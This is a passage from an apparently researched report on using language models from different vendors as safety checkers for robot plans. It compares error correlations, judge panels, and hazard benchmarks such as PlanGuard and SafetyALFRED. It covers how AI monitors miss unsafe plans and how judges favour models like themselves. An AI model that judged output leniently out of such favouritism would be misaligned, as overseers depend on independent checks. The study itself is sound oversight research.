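| Same base architecture | 7.6 points | No data |
| Both much more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

On Helm, accuracy affects agreement far more than company does. Two very accurate models from different companies would agree about 11 points more often than two average models from the same company. On HuggingFace, where the models' architectures were also known, sharing a company and architecture matters more than accuracy. It raises a pair's agreement by about 14 points, nearly three times the increase for a pair of very accurate models. Builders usually choose from the most accurate models, and for those models, using a different vendor gives less protection against shared errors than the averages suggest.

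Part of the effect of accuracy may come from the questions. A strong model gets the easy ones right, so its mistakes are concentrated on questions with a very plausible wrong option. Some answers marked wrong may also be correct. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, looked at seven exam questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions are rare, and Bradley found that every pair of models shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict, so faulty keys explain only a little of the overlap.

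A different company name doesn't guarantee a different model. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. A builder who used one as planner and the other as checker would get almost no diversity, at least on these questions.

### A measure that allows for accuracy

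Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) that allows for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared. If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, we would expect both to be right on 64% of the questions and both to be wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option on a third of that 4%, so chance agreement is about 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 80% of the questions, their CAPA score is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. Unrelated models score 0, and identical models that are certain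 of their answers score 1.

Unlike an ordinary correlation between errors, the measure treats different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that are 51% and 49% sure of the same option count as nearly alike, even though they would give different answers.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge written answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers. This task is closer to plan checking than a comparison of two models' exam answers is. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

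All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, whether or not those models came from the judge's own family. The correlations between score and similarity, adjusted for the judged models' accuracy, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Whether the cause is favouritism or shared misconceptions, choosing a judge from another family does not avoid the problem if the two models are alike.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Their judges were open models from 2024, so newer measurements are a better guide to the models available today.

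### Nine judges and two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct.

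The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. To translate this into a number of independent judges, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Here *k* is the number of judges. If their errors are unrelated, the denominator is 1 and nine judges count as nine votes. If they always fail together, the denominator is *k* and nine judges count as one vote. At an average correlation of 0.391, nine judges count as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 2.6.

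A majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas judges with the same accuracy but independent errors would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

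By the same formula, groups of ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent votes. That comparison is biased in people's favor because their majority label defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

A planner and one checker with a correlation of 0.391 would be worth about 1.4 independent votes. However, the formula is for voting, and a plan checker has a veto. Adding a checker with a veto can never let more bad plans through, but its false rejections add to those of any other checkers.

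A builder who adds a second checker needs to know how often all three models fail together, and correlations between pairs can't settle that. Suppose three models each miss two of four hazards, and each pair has exactly one miss in common. In both arrangements below, every model and every pair has the same record:

| | Arrangement 1: models that miss it | Arrangement 2: models that miss it |
|---|---|---|
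| Hazard 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| Hazard 2 | A and C | A |
| Hazard 3 | B and C | B |
| Hazard 4 | None | C |

In the first arrangement, at least one model catches every hazard. In the second, all three miss hazard 1. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves the general point and gives evidence that real models are closer to the second arrangement. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. That is about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicts from the pairwise correlations, although the 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems.

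### Another family or another size?

Studies so far show that models from different vendors share many errors, and a checker from the planner's own family may share somewhat more. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.389 between judges from different families and about 0.436 between judges from the same family. Only two of the 36 pairs came from the same family, so the comparison is weak. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different vendors: Claude with Gemini (0.603), GPT-4o with Claude (0.588), and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.564). When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel's effective number of independent votes fell to 1.93.

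Chen measured the same gap with 15 newer models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered a mix of mostly easy questions and a harder exam.

Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open models whether fixed statements were true or false. To compare model families, they used two types of probe, which are simple classifiers trained to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. The two types gave somewhat different correlations.

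The last two columns of the table show what the joint-failure formula gives for each correlation, again with an invented failure rate of 10% for each model.

| Measurement | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Both fail, same family | Both fail, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.436 | 0.389 | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Chen, mostly easy questions | 0.528 | 0.459 | 5.8% | 5.1% |
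| Chen, harder exam | 0.402 | 0.380 | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| *Beyond Self-Checking* | 0.77 | 0.54 | 7.9% | 5.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowers the correlation in every row, but outside the last row it prevents fewer than one joint failure per 100 cases. Gorbett and colleagues also counted joint failures directly. With the first probe, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. With the second probe, different-family pairs did worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Differences in the models' accuracy easily outweighed the small drop in correlation.

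*Beyond Self-Checking* reports a much larger gap for Sup but doesn't state what its two correlations measure. They most likely measure whether two models got the same questions right or wrong on Humanity's Last Exam, the very difficult test on which the system was run. Sup AI, the company behind the system, reports 0.54 for a single pair, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and 0.75 for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, which also come from different vendors. The 0.54 may therefore be a favourable example rather than an average, and the second pair is almost as correlated as the models from the same family.

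Sup AI uses these two pairs to argue that a less correlated partner is better than a more accurate one. Its own accuracy figures allow a check. Gemini 3 Pro answered 44.7% of the questions correctly, GPT-5 Pro 39.5% and Grok 4 29.1%. If the correlations do refer to right and wrong answers, the formula gives these results:

| Partner for Gemini 3 Pro | Correlation | Partner's failure rate | Both fail |
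|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.54 | 71.0% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 0.75 | 60.5% | 51.6% |

The pairs are practically tied because Grok's lower correlation almost exactly makes up for its lower accuracy. The full Sup system beat the best single model by 7.4 percentage points. But it also weights answers by confidence, retries uncertain ones and assembles new answers from parts of old ones, so the gain can't be credited to the choice of vendors alone.

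Error correlations are higher still in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and describes these as three to five times the usual level among people. Some of that overlap is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Spotting a hot pan next to a cloth is different, because the information needed to recognize the danger is already available.

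### An older problem in software

Engineers faced the same problem with ordinary programs in the 1980s. For safety-critical systems, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. This works best if the teams' mistakes are unrelated. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they are, using 27 programs that students at two universities had written from one specification. They ran each program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

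Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained in 1985 why programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, and every program is more likely to fail on the hard ones. Suppose 80 plans in 100 are so easy to judge that no checker gets them wrong, and every checker has an even chance of getting each of the other 20 wrong. Each checker then fails on 10 plans in 100. Two checkers both fail on a quarter of the hard plans, or five in 100, whereas independent errors would coincide on only one in 100.

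In general, if *d* is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given case, then

chance that both fail = (average of d)² + variance of d

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. It is zero only if every case is equally hard. Otherwise, the two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to versions developed by different methods. A case that is hard for one method may be easy for another. The variance is then replaced by a covariance, which measures whether the two methods find the same cases hard:

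chance that both fail = average of d₁ × average of d₂ + covariance of d₁ and d₂

If the two checkers each have 20 hard plans but share only 10, they both fail on 2.5 plans in 100. If they share none, they never fail together, whereas independent errors would sometimes coincide. Another vendor's model is therefore valuable as a checker only to the extent that different plans are hard for it.

When Kohli shuffled the judges' errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. If human disagreement captured what makes an item hard for a model, most of the correlation would have remained. The drop suggests that some items are easy for people but hard for models from several vendors, which would be worrying if household hazards were among them.

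Researchers have since repeated the old experiment with programs written by language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises two results. In one, a majority vote of three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, mixing models made failures less correlated, but reliability improved by less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent. The improvement depended much more on which models were combined than on the programming language or the prompts.

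Two programs that fail on the same input don't necessarily contain the same fault. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which tests programs written by twelve models in five languages, concludes that manual inspection is still the most reliable way to tell whether the faults are the same. Plan checkers can also make the same error for different reasons. One may approve the plan with the hot pan because it lacks information about how long a pan stays hot, and another because it overlooks the cloth. Listing nearby objects more clearly could fix the second problem but not the first.

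### Shared data and borrowed labels

Models from different vendors may find the same cases hard because they are trained on much of the same material. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* names overlapping public text as one cause, along with common base models and shared tests that every company tries to do well on. Davidson and colleagues found that models neither produce nor recognise very rare facts. If all the vendors train on the same public web, a robot hazard that people seldom write about will be rare in every model's training data, and the models could all miss it.

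Distillation is a more direct way for models to end up with the same errors. A company trains one model on another model's answers, as DeepSeek did with the Qwen models that Lu and colleagues tested, and the trained model can learn the mistakes along with the knowledge.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares language-model judges with two classifiers that grade a text against written criteria and return only probabilities. One classifier, Perplexity's Decider, is a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8, and its training code uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to label some of the examples. If a builder used the Decider to check a GPT-5.6 planner, the checker would come from a different vendor but would have been trained partly on labels from the planner's own model family.

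For each classifier, the researchers took 84 confident mistakes, the top 12 from each of seven datasets that mostly use scales with several levels. They then checked how three judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had graded the same items. They estimated how much agreement independent errors would produce from how often each judge gave the classifier's wrong grade to other items with the same criterion and correct grade.

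| Classifier | Judges' verdicts that repeat its confident mistakes | Expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, from TypeSafe | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

Even very different kinds of model shared most of the mistakes. The vendors' more expensive models repeated them, and so did the cheaper ones when they reasoned for longer.

These are the worst cases, however. Across all Jev's mistakes on these scales, the judges repeated 9 to 34 percentage points more than expected, depending on the dataset. Human graders had also disagreed about most of the items behind Jev's confident mistakes, so some may have been matters of opinion. The Decider, which has a known link to OpenAI, had slightly less overlap than Jev, whose training data are secret. The example shows how vendors' models become related, but it doesn't measure how much of the overlap distillation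 causes. To measure that, someone would have to train similar models with and without the shared material.

Because the vendor's name is such a weak indicator of shared errors, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better one in the models' writing. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* describes how they collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them, as in a zip file, first separately and then in pairs. Two answers that shrink more when compressed together have more structure in common. They adjusted the result for length and character frequency.

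Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. The average correlation was a modest −0.22 after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. Teams of five models chosen by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable teams. That improvement is useful for a measure that doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it is too small to establish that a particular checker is independent of a particular planner.

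### Why another vendor's checker can still help

High overlap between the errors of different vendors' models is compatible with the gains Lu and colleagues found from cross-family checking. They measured those gains against a model checking itself, whereas the overlap studies compare models against complete independence. A checker from another family can be much better than the planner's own model and still be far from independent of the planner.

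In the medical-image experiment, models that answered a question again repeated the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. By a rough calculation using Kohli's average correlations and failure rates of 10%, a checker from the planner's family would miss about 49% of the planner's mistakes, and one from another family would miss about 45%. An independent checker would miss 10%. These numbers come from different tasks and models, so only their order deserves much trust. But they suggest that most of the benefit comes from using a different model, even one from the same family, and that switching to another vendor adds only a little.

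Chen found that when the models were equally good, a mixture with less correlated errors beat repeated answers from one model. But combinations rarely beat the best single model without a reliable way to tell which model was right on a given question.

Exam results may also overstate how much a checker's errors overlap with the planner's. In most of these studies, each model answers the question from scratch, and the researchers compare the answers. A checker sees a finished plan and may recognise a mistake that it would have made itself. GPT-4o often recognised such mistakes when it judged its own harmful plans in Taheri and colleagues' test. A checker is less likely to recognise the mistake if both models lack the relevant fact.

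How often two models fail together depends more on which models are paired than on whether they come from the same family. The correlations between Kohli's judges ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. If each judge failed on 10% of cases, the least correlated pair would fail together on 2.4% of cases and the most correlated pair on 6.4%. That gap of 4 percentage points is about ten times the average gap between same-family and cross-family pairs. Among the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the rate at which both models accepted false statements ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

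## What have comparisons on robot plans found?

One study of household robot tasks tested several language models in every pairing of planner and checker. Same-model and different-model pairs did about equally well. But people wrote the original action sequences, so the study did not test whether a model approves its own plan.

### Four models in every pairing

Hariharan and colleagues took 100 recordings from TEACh, a collection of household tasks that people carried out in a simulator. The recordings covered 15 goals and 1,408 actions. The researchers marked by hand which actions were unnecessary or contradictory and where an action was missing.

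They then used OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout as both judge (the checker) and planner, giving 16 pairings. The judge criticised the recording and the planner rewrote it. The table shows recall (the share of marked errors that the judge flagged), followed in brackets by precision (the share of the judge's flags that were real errors). Same-model pairs are in bold.

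| Judge | Planner: o4-mini | Planner: DeepSeek-R1 | Planner: Gemini 2.5 | Planner: Llama 4 Scout | Judge's average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | **88% (90%)** | 90% (80%) | 85% (91%) | 89% (87%) | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% (99%) | **68% (100%)** | 62% (100%) | 66% (98%) | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84% (98%) | 86% (97%) | **89% (99%)** | 89% (96%) | 87.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% (92%) | 81% (90%) | 79% (93%) | **75% (89%)** | 77.8% |

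Average recall is 80.0% for the four same-model pairs and 79.3% for the twelve different-model pairs. Every model has the same weight in both averages, so differences in ability cancel out. The 0.7-point gap is much smaller than the 23-point gap between the best and worst judges.

Whether switching to a different-model checker catches more errors depends on the planner. With DeepSeek-R1 as planner, all three other checkers caught more errors than DeepSeek-R1 did, by 13 to 22 points. With o4-mini or Gemini as planner, every other checker caught fewer errors than the planner itself did, by 4 to 27 points.

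Hariharan and colleagues say that models generally did best when paired with themselves. On the F-score, which combines recall and precision, this was true of three of the four judges. On recall alone, only DeepSeek-R1 did better with itself than with any other model. Gemini did equally well with itself and Llama, o4-mini did better with DeepSeek-R1, and Llama did worst with itself. The average F-score was 86.4 for same-model pairs and 85.3 for the rest, but the paper gives no margin of error, so the difference could be due to chance.

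The main limit is that the original sequences came from humans. In the first round, a judge reads the same human recording whichever model is the planner. The planner can affect the result only through its edits, which the judge sees in later rounds. A same-model pair therefore tests, at most, how a model reviews its own edits to a human's plan.

The errors were also mostly about efficiency and completeness, such as picking up a remote control during a cooking task. In one false alarm, a judge struck out the second "pick up plate" in a plan for setting a dinner table as a repeat, although the person was fetching a second plate. The test included no safety hazards like a hot pan beside a dishcloth.

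### What training a checker adds

Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice, Act Once*, tested checking on plans that a model wrote one action at a time. In their system, VEGAS, the planner proposes 16 candidates for the next action, with reasons, and the checker judges each candidate "yes" or "no" five times. The robot performs the action with the most yeses, so the checker chooses between actions but never stops the robot.

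Singhi and colleagues started both the planner and the checker from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small Alibaba model that takes in images. They trained the planner on successful runs. They then used two sets of simulated household tasks to compare an untrained checker with one trained on examples of failure.

| Checker | Success on LangR | Success on EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 44% |
| Same base model, untrained | 64% | 44% |
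| Same base model, trained on failures | 71% | 49% |

A repeat on EB-ALFRED with Google's Gemma 3 4B gave 48%, 48% and 51%. On LangR, at least one of the ten actions the untrained checker chose from was correct 89% of the time, according to OpenAI's o3. But the checker couldn't pick out the correct actions reliably enough to beat the planner's first choice.

To make the training examples, o3 wrote versions of successful runs with plausible mistakes, such as fetching an apple instead of a banana. It also explained why each action was right or wrong. In one test case, the trained checker rejected the planner's proposal to pick up a sponge when the request was for a "sports object".

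Because o3 comes from another vendor, the trained checker may have acquired some of o3's knowledge. Singhi and colleagues also tried a teacher from the checker's own family, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Success on LangR was 69%, a gain of four points, compared with six for o3. The two-point difference could be due to o3's greater ability or to its different training.

The small trained checker also improved much larger planners on EB-ALFRED:

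| Planner | Alone | With the small Qwen checker | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 30% | 38% | 8 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19% | 23% | 4 points |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 24% | 35% | 11 points |

The gain for the planner from the checker's own family falls between the other two, so there is no sign of a family effect. But the comparison couldn't isolate one, because the planners differ in size and ability and all three had the same checker. The checker had also been trained on thousands of runs of this kind of task, and the large planners had not, so that training alone could explain why it helped them.

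Singhi and colleagues trained small planners and checkers from both Qwen and Gemma, but they paired each of these planners only with a checker from its own base model. Swapping the two checkers would have shown whether either planner did better with a checker from the other family.

A version of the checker that received no camera image did as well on LangR and only slightly worse on EB-ALFRED (47.5% against 49%). It could still read the planner's reasons, which describe the scene. But if the planner mistook a dishcloth for a heatproof mat, its reasons would describe a mat, and this checker would have no image to reveal the mistake. Good results on these tasks therefore aren't evidence that a checker can correct the planner's misperceptions.

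### Do other models know about other hazards?

Two benchmarks give some idea of how often one model recognises dangers that another doesn't, although neither has one model check another's plans.

Zhang and colleagues built the first, *DESPITE*, from 12,279 planning tasks that each contain a danger. In one task, based on a hospital record of a ten-year-old who cut a finger on a knife, a robot has to throw away a knife from a cluttered counter. It can grasp the blade or take one extra step to find the handle. The model is told that the knife is sharp and the counter is cluttered, but not the rule that makes grasping the blade dangerous.

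The researchers measured how often each model's plan avoided the danger, including plans the robot couldn't have carried out. On 1,044 tasks chosen for difficulty, 18 open models avoided it 38% to 57% of the time. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort reached 81%, and two Gemini Pro models reached 72% and 74%. GPT-5.1 without extended reasoning reached only 55%, about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. So two models from the same vendor can differ far more in hazard awareness than two from different vendors.

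Models with equal scores may still miss different hazards. The supplement to *DESPITE* has some evidence on whether they do, from seven smaller models from six vendors that attempted all 12,279 tasks. All seven chose the dangerous action on 362 tasks, compared with the one or two expected if their failures were independent. All seven avoided the danger on 3,601 tasks, compared with about 960 expected under the same assumption.

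The supplement also gives the number of tasks on which one model failed, two failed, and so on. Those counts imply an average correlation of about 0.34 between two models' failures, close to the 0.39 that Kohli found among judges of sentence pairs. The seven models failed on 30% of tasks on average. At that rate and correlation, when one model fails by choosing the danger, a second would also choose it a little over half the time, compared with 30% if their failures were independent.

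All seven models failed on 5.6% of tasks where the danger was to surrounding objects or other third parties, compared with 2.8% of tasks where a person was at risk. A cloth catching fire beside a pan, for example, is at first a danger to surrounding objects.

The published counts don't list which models failed on the same tasks, so they can't show whether the two OpenAI models in the group shared more failures than models from different vendors. The counts also measure how well the models plan rather than how well they check plans.

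### When the same model takes a second look

In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how much a second check adds. They placed hazards in simulated kitchens, including a lit burner, metal in a microwave and a phone in a sink. Each model saw the same scene separately as a safety judge, which only had to name the hazard, and as a planner, which was told to fix any hazard before continuing its task.

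The paper reports how often each model recognised the hazard as judge, how often it fixed the hazard as planner, and how often the two results agreed. From these we can calculate how often the same model failed in both roles:

share failed in both roles = (1 + agreement − share recognised − share fixed) ÷ 2

For Qwen3-VL 32B, the share of hazards that the planner failed to fix and the judge also missed is (1 + 0.556 − 0.572 − 0.197) ÷ 2, or about 39%. The planner failed to fix 80% of hazards, so the judge missed 39 ÷ 80, or 49%, of those. This rate measures nearly the same thing as a same-model checker's false-acceptance rate on its own planner's failures, except that the judge looked at the scene and not at the planner's next step.

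The table gives this figure for five models that received a written description of the scene along with the image. The six kinds of hazard count equally toward the figure.

| Model in both roles | Hazards the planner didn't fix | Hazards the judge missed, overall | Hazards the judge missed among those the planner didn't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 59% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 88% | 39% | 44% |
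| Qwen3-VL 32B | 80% | 43% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5-ER | 54% | 22% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (100 examples) | 40% | 8% | 16% |

When acting as judges, four of the five models recognised more than half of the hazards they had failed to fix as planners. All five did worse on those hazards than on hazards in general. A checker's average score on a standard test would therefore overstate how well it recognises the hazards that a planner using the same model fails to fix.

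The judges also raised many false alarms. In scenes where the researchers had placed no hazard, these five reported one 57% to 87% of the time, so a robot that stopped at every warning would get little done.

Torres-Fonseca and colleagues reviewed 162 faulty responses by hand. In 55, the model recognised the hazard as judge but did not act on it as planner. In 43, it failed to perceive the hazard in either role. In another 11, it perceived the objects but did not identify the danger. One model judged a cup and spoon in a microwave to be safe, then, as planner, chose to switch the microwave on. A second check by the same model could catch the 55 hazards it had recognised as judge. The 54 hazards it failed to perceive or identify required a better view or a model with more knowledge.

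The researchers then gave the judge's answer to a planner running on the same model. For Qwen3-VL 32B, the share of hazards fixed rose from 20% to 33%. For metal or flammable objects in a microwave, it rose from under 1% to 71%, so the model could identify this danger as a judge but had rarely fixed it as a planner. For lit burners, however, the share fell from 71% to 44%. No run used a judge from a different model.

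Torres-Fonseca and colleagues don't report which scenes different models missed in common, but the models' separate miss rates show how small the overlap could be. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 32B missed 84% of open cabinets, a tripping and collision hazard, and Google's Gemma 3 27B missed 98.6%. Both models must therefore have missed the hazard in at least 82.6% of the open-cabinet scenes. Switching from Qwen to Gemma would not help with this hazard.

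Switching to Gemini 1.5-ER, also from Google, would help with open cabinets, because it recognised 60% of them. However, it recognised only 75% of the objects left on a dirty floor, while Qwen2.5-VL 72B recognised all of them. So another model can add knowledge about hazards, but how much depends on the model and the hazard.

### Several vendors' checkers on the same plans

*PlanGuard* comes closest to a direct test. Its test set contains 1,992 plans from six planners, half safe and half unsafe, each with an image of the scene. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Qwen3.5 models judged the plans with the same prompt. The last row shows PlanGuard-2B, a small Qwen3.5 model that the researchers trained on 13,692 labelled plans. The two error rates are calculated from the accuracy and F-scores in the paper.

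| Checker | Correct verdicts | Unsafe plans passed | Safe plans blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 32% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 24% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 81.4% | 18% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.5% | 14% | 27% |
| PlanGuard-2B | 87.2% | 13% | 13% |

The four checkers not trained on the task are within two points of each other in accuracy but differ greatly in strictness. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude would cut false acceptances by more than half but triple false rejections. A stricter prompt for GPT-5.5 might have had the same effect. PlanGuard-2B passed about as few unsafe plans as Claude and blocked half as many safe ones. As with VEGAS, training a small model on the task helped more than using a larger model or switching vendors.

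At least one of the six planners, Qwen3-VL-32B, is from the same model family as the two Qwen checkers. If those checkers judged its plans more leniently than the other two did, after adjusting for each checker's overall strictness, that would suggest that checkers favor plans from their own family. The paper doesn't break the results down by planner and checker, but the researchers could do so with the verdicts they already have.

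But the test set leaves out some of the shared errors that matter here. Three language models labelled the plans by majority vote, and human experts then removed plans with wrong or unresolved labels. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes the plans that misled most of the models. In a separate check on about 137 training plans, the majority label disagreed with the experts' label on 4%.

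A checker's input can also matter as much as the choice of model. *PlanGuard* includes a test on 100 plans in which every step looks safe alone but the order may create a danger, just as putting napkins beside a stove becomes dangerous once a burner is lit. PlanGuard-2B was right on 67% of these plans when it read each plan whole and on 56% when it judged each step separately.

*Verify2Act* changed the simulation that its critic relied on. With one alternative simulation, the critic failed to verify 38% of plans within its limit, and the robot carried them out anyway. These unverified plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the plans the critic had approved, so its approval did not predict success.

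### The experiment still missing

No published test appears to have had several planners write unsafe plans and several equally capable checkers judge all of them. Taheri and colleagues used one model in every role, and in the studies that mixed model families, the models also differed in ability or training.

Much of the material for such a test already exists. In the *DESPITE* runs, the seven smaller models wrote about 21,000 plans that achieved their goals but were unsafe, a figure calculated from each model's published success and safety rates. An ordinary program labelled the plans by applying written danger rules. DeepSeek-V3.1 drafted those rules, so its blind spots could affect the labels even though people reviewed every task. This matters most for any DeepSeek model in the test, which may share those blind spots.

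Three of the seven models are well matched. Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided the danger on 70% to 72% of tasks, and each wrote between 2,500 and 3,100 unsafe plans that worked. An experiment could go like this:

1. Take every unsafe plan from the three models, and a similar number of their safe ones.
2. Have each model read all the plans in fresh conversations, with the task's facts but without the danger rules or the author's name, and rate the danger from 0 to 100.
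3. Set each checker's cut-off so that all three block the same share of safe plans, say 10%.
4. Compare how often each checker passes its own unsafe plans and the other models' unsafe plans, allowing for how hard each planner's mistakes are to spot.

The researchers would also need to test the three checkers on plans from an unrelated fourth model, because models that are similarly good at avoiding danger may not be similarly good at spotting it.

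The gap could be small, since the rough calculation from Kohli's correlations gave miss rates of 49% for a checker from the planner's family and 45% for one from another family. By the usual statistical rule, each checker would need to check about 2,400 unsafe plans to detect a gap of that size reliably. Each of the three planners has produced that many.

A comparison of three unrelated models can show whether using a different model as the checker helps, but not whether that model has to come from another vendor. Testing the vendor question also requires a related model of similar ability for each planner. The only related models among the seven are GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, and they are poorly matched in ability, since nano avoided the danger on 52% of tasks and mini on 88%.

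The *DESPITE* tasks also state every relevant fact in writing, so they don't test whether a model would overlook something in a photograph, such as the dishcloth. Testing whether different vendors' models misread the same scene would require a second version of the experiment with images. People would also need to label the plans without first discarding those that misled the models.

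## When is a second vendor's model worth using, and how should the pair be tested?

Switching to another vendor's model is one of several ways to improve a same-model checker, and each removes different errors. The examples in the table come from the kitchen plan, in which the robot puts a hot pan beside a dishcloth and later reaches into a closed cupboard.

| Change to the check | Errors it can remove | Errors it leaves |
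|---|---|---|
| A fresh conversation | Approvals caused by the earlier conversation | Anything the model doesn't know or misreads |
| A stronger checker | Hazards that the planner's model doesn't know | Objects missing from the scene description |
| Training on failures | Mistakes like those in the training examples | Unfamiliar mistakes |
| Checks written from the task, before the checker sees the plan | Mistakes that look reasonable once the checker has read the plan | A misunderstanding of the request or the room |
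| A symbolic verifier | The closed cupboard, and anything else covered by a written rule | The dishcloth, unless somebody wrote a rule for it |
| Another vendor's model | Gaps and misreadings peculiar to the planner's model | Gaps that both models share |

Checking the plan with the same model in a fresh conversation takes little extra work, so it makes sense to try that first, but it may not be enough. An early version of QED, a system that writes mathematical proofs, used the same model, in separate calls, to write and check proofs. *QED* (2026) reports that the checker still often missed subtle flaws.

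Training a checker can help more than switching to a second vendor's model. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models checked solutions much more accurately after training in verification, whether the solutions were their own or another model's. That study used reasoning problems, but training also improved VEGAS's checker on robot tasks. A builder with good records of the planner's failures could therefore try training a small checker before paying for another large one.

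### Checks written before the checker sees the plan

A checker can adopt a planner's mistaken assumptions from the plan itself, even in a fresh conversation. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured a similar effect in software. They had five models from four vendors write tests for faulty programs written by language models. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty program caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone caught about 25%.

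Starting a fresh conversation was not enough by itself. In fresh conversations, the models caught about 13 percentage points fewer faults when given both the program and the description than when given the description alone. Prompting them to reason step by step didn't close the gap. The researchers used the same five models in every condition, so withholding the program helped without a change of vendor. About three quarters of the faults still went undetected, but the researchers had deliberately left out the easy ones.

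A robot builder could use this method by asking the checker to list the conditions the plan must meet before showing it the plan. Given the request and a view of the kitchen, the checker might write that nothing flammable may be next to a hot pan. The planner's choice of where to put the pan can't influence that list.

*Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning* (Alwani and Wang) combined this idea with a change of model family. When one model wrote both the solution to a math problem and its checks, the false-acceptance rate was 13.8%. The rate rose from 1.4% on the easiest problems to 30.8% on the hardest, because errors in the solution carried over into the checks.

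The alternative, X-SGRV, has a model from another family read only the problem and write short programs that test a proposed answer. The system filters out unreliable programs and accepts an answer only if the remaining ones agree. It accepted 171 of 498 answers (34%), and all 171 were correct. On competition problems published after the solver's training, the share accepted fell to between 3% and 12%. A robot would be of little use if so few of its plans were approved.

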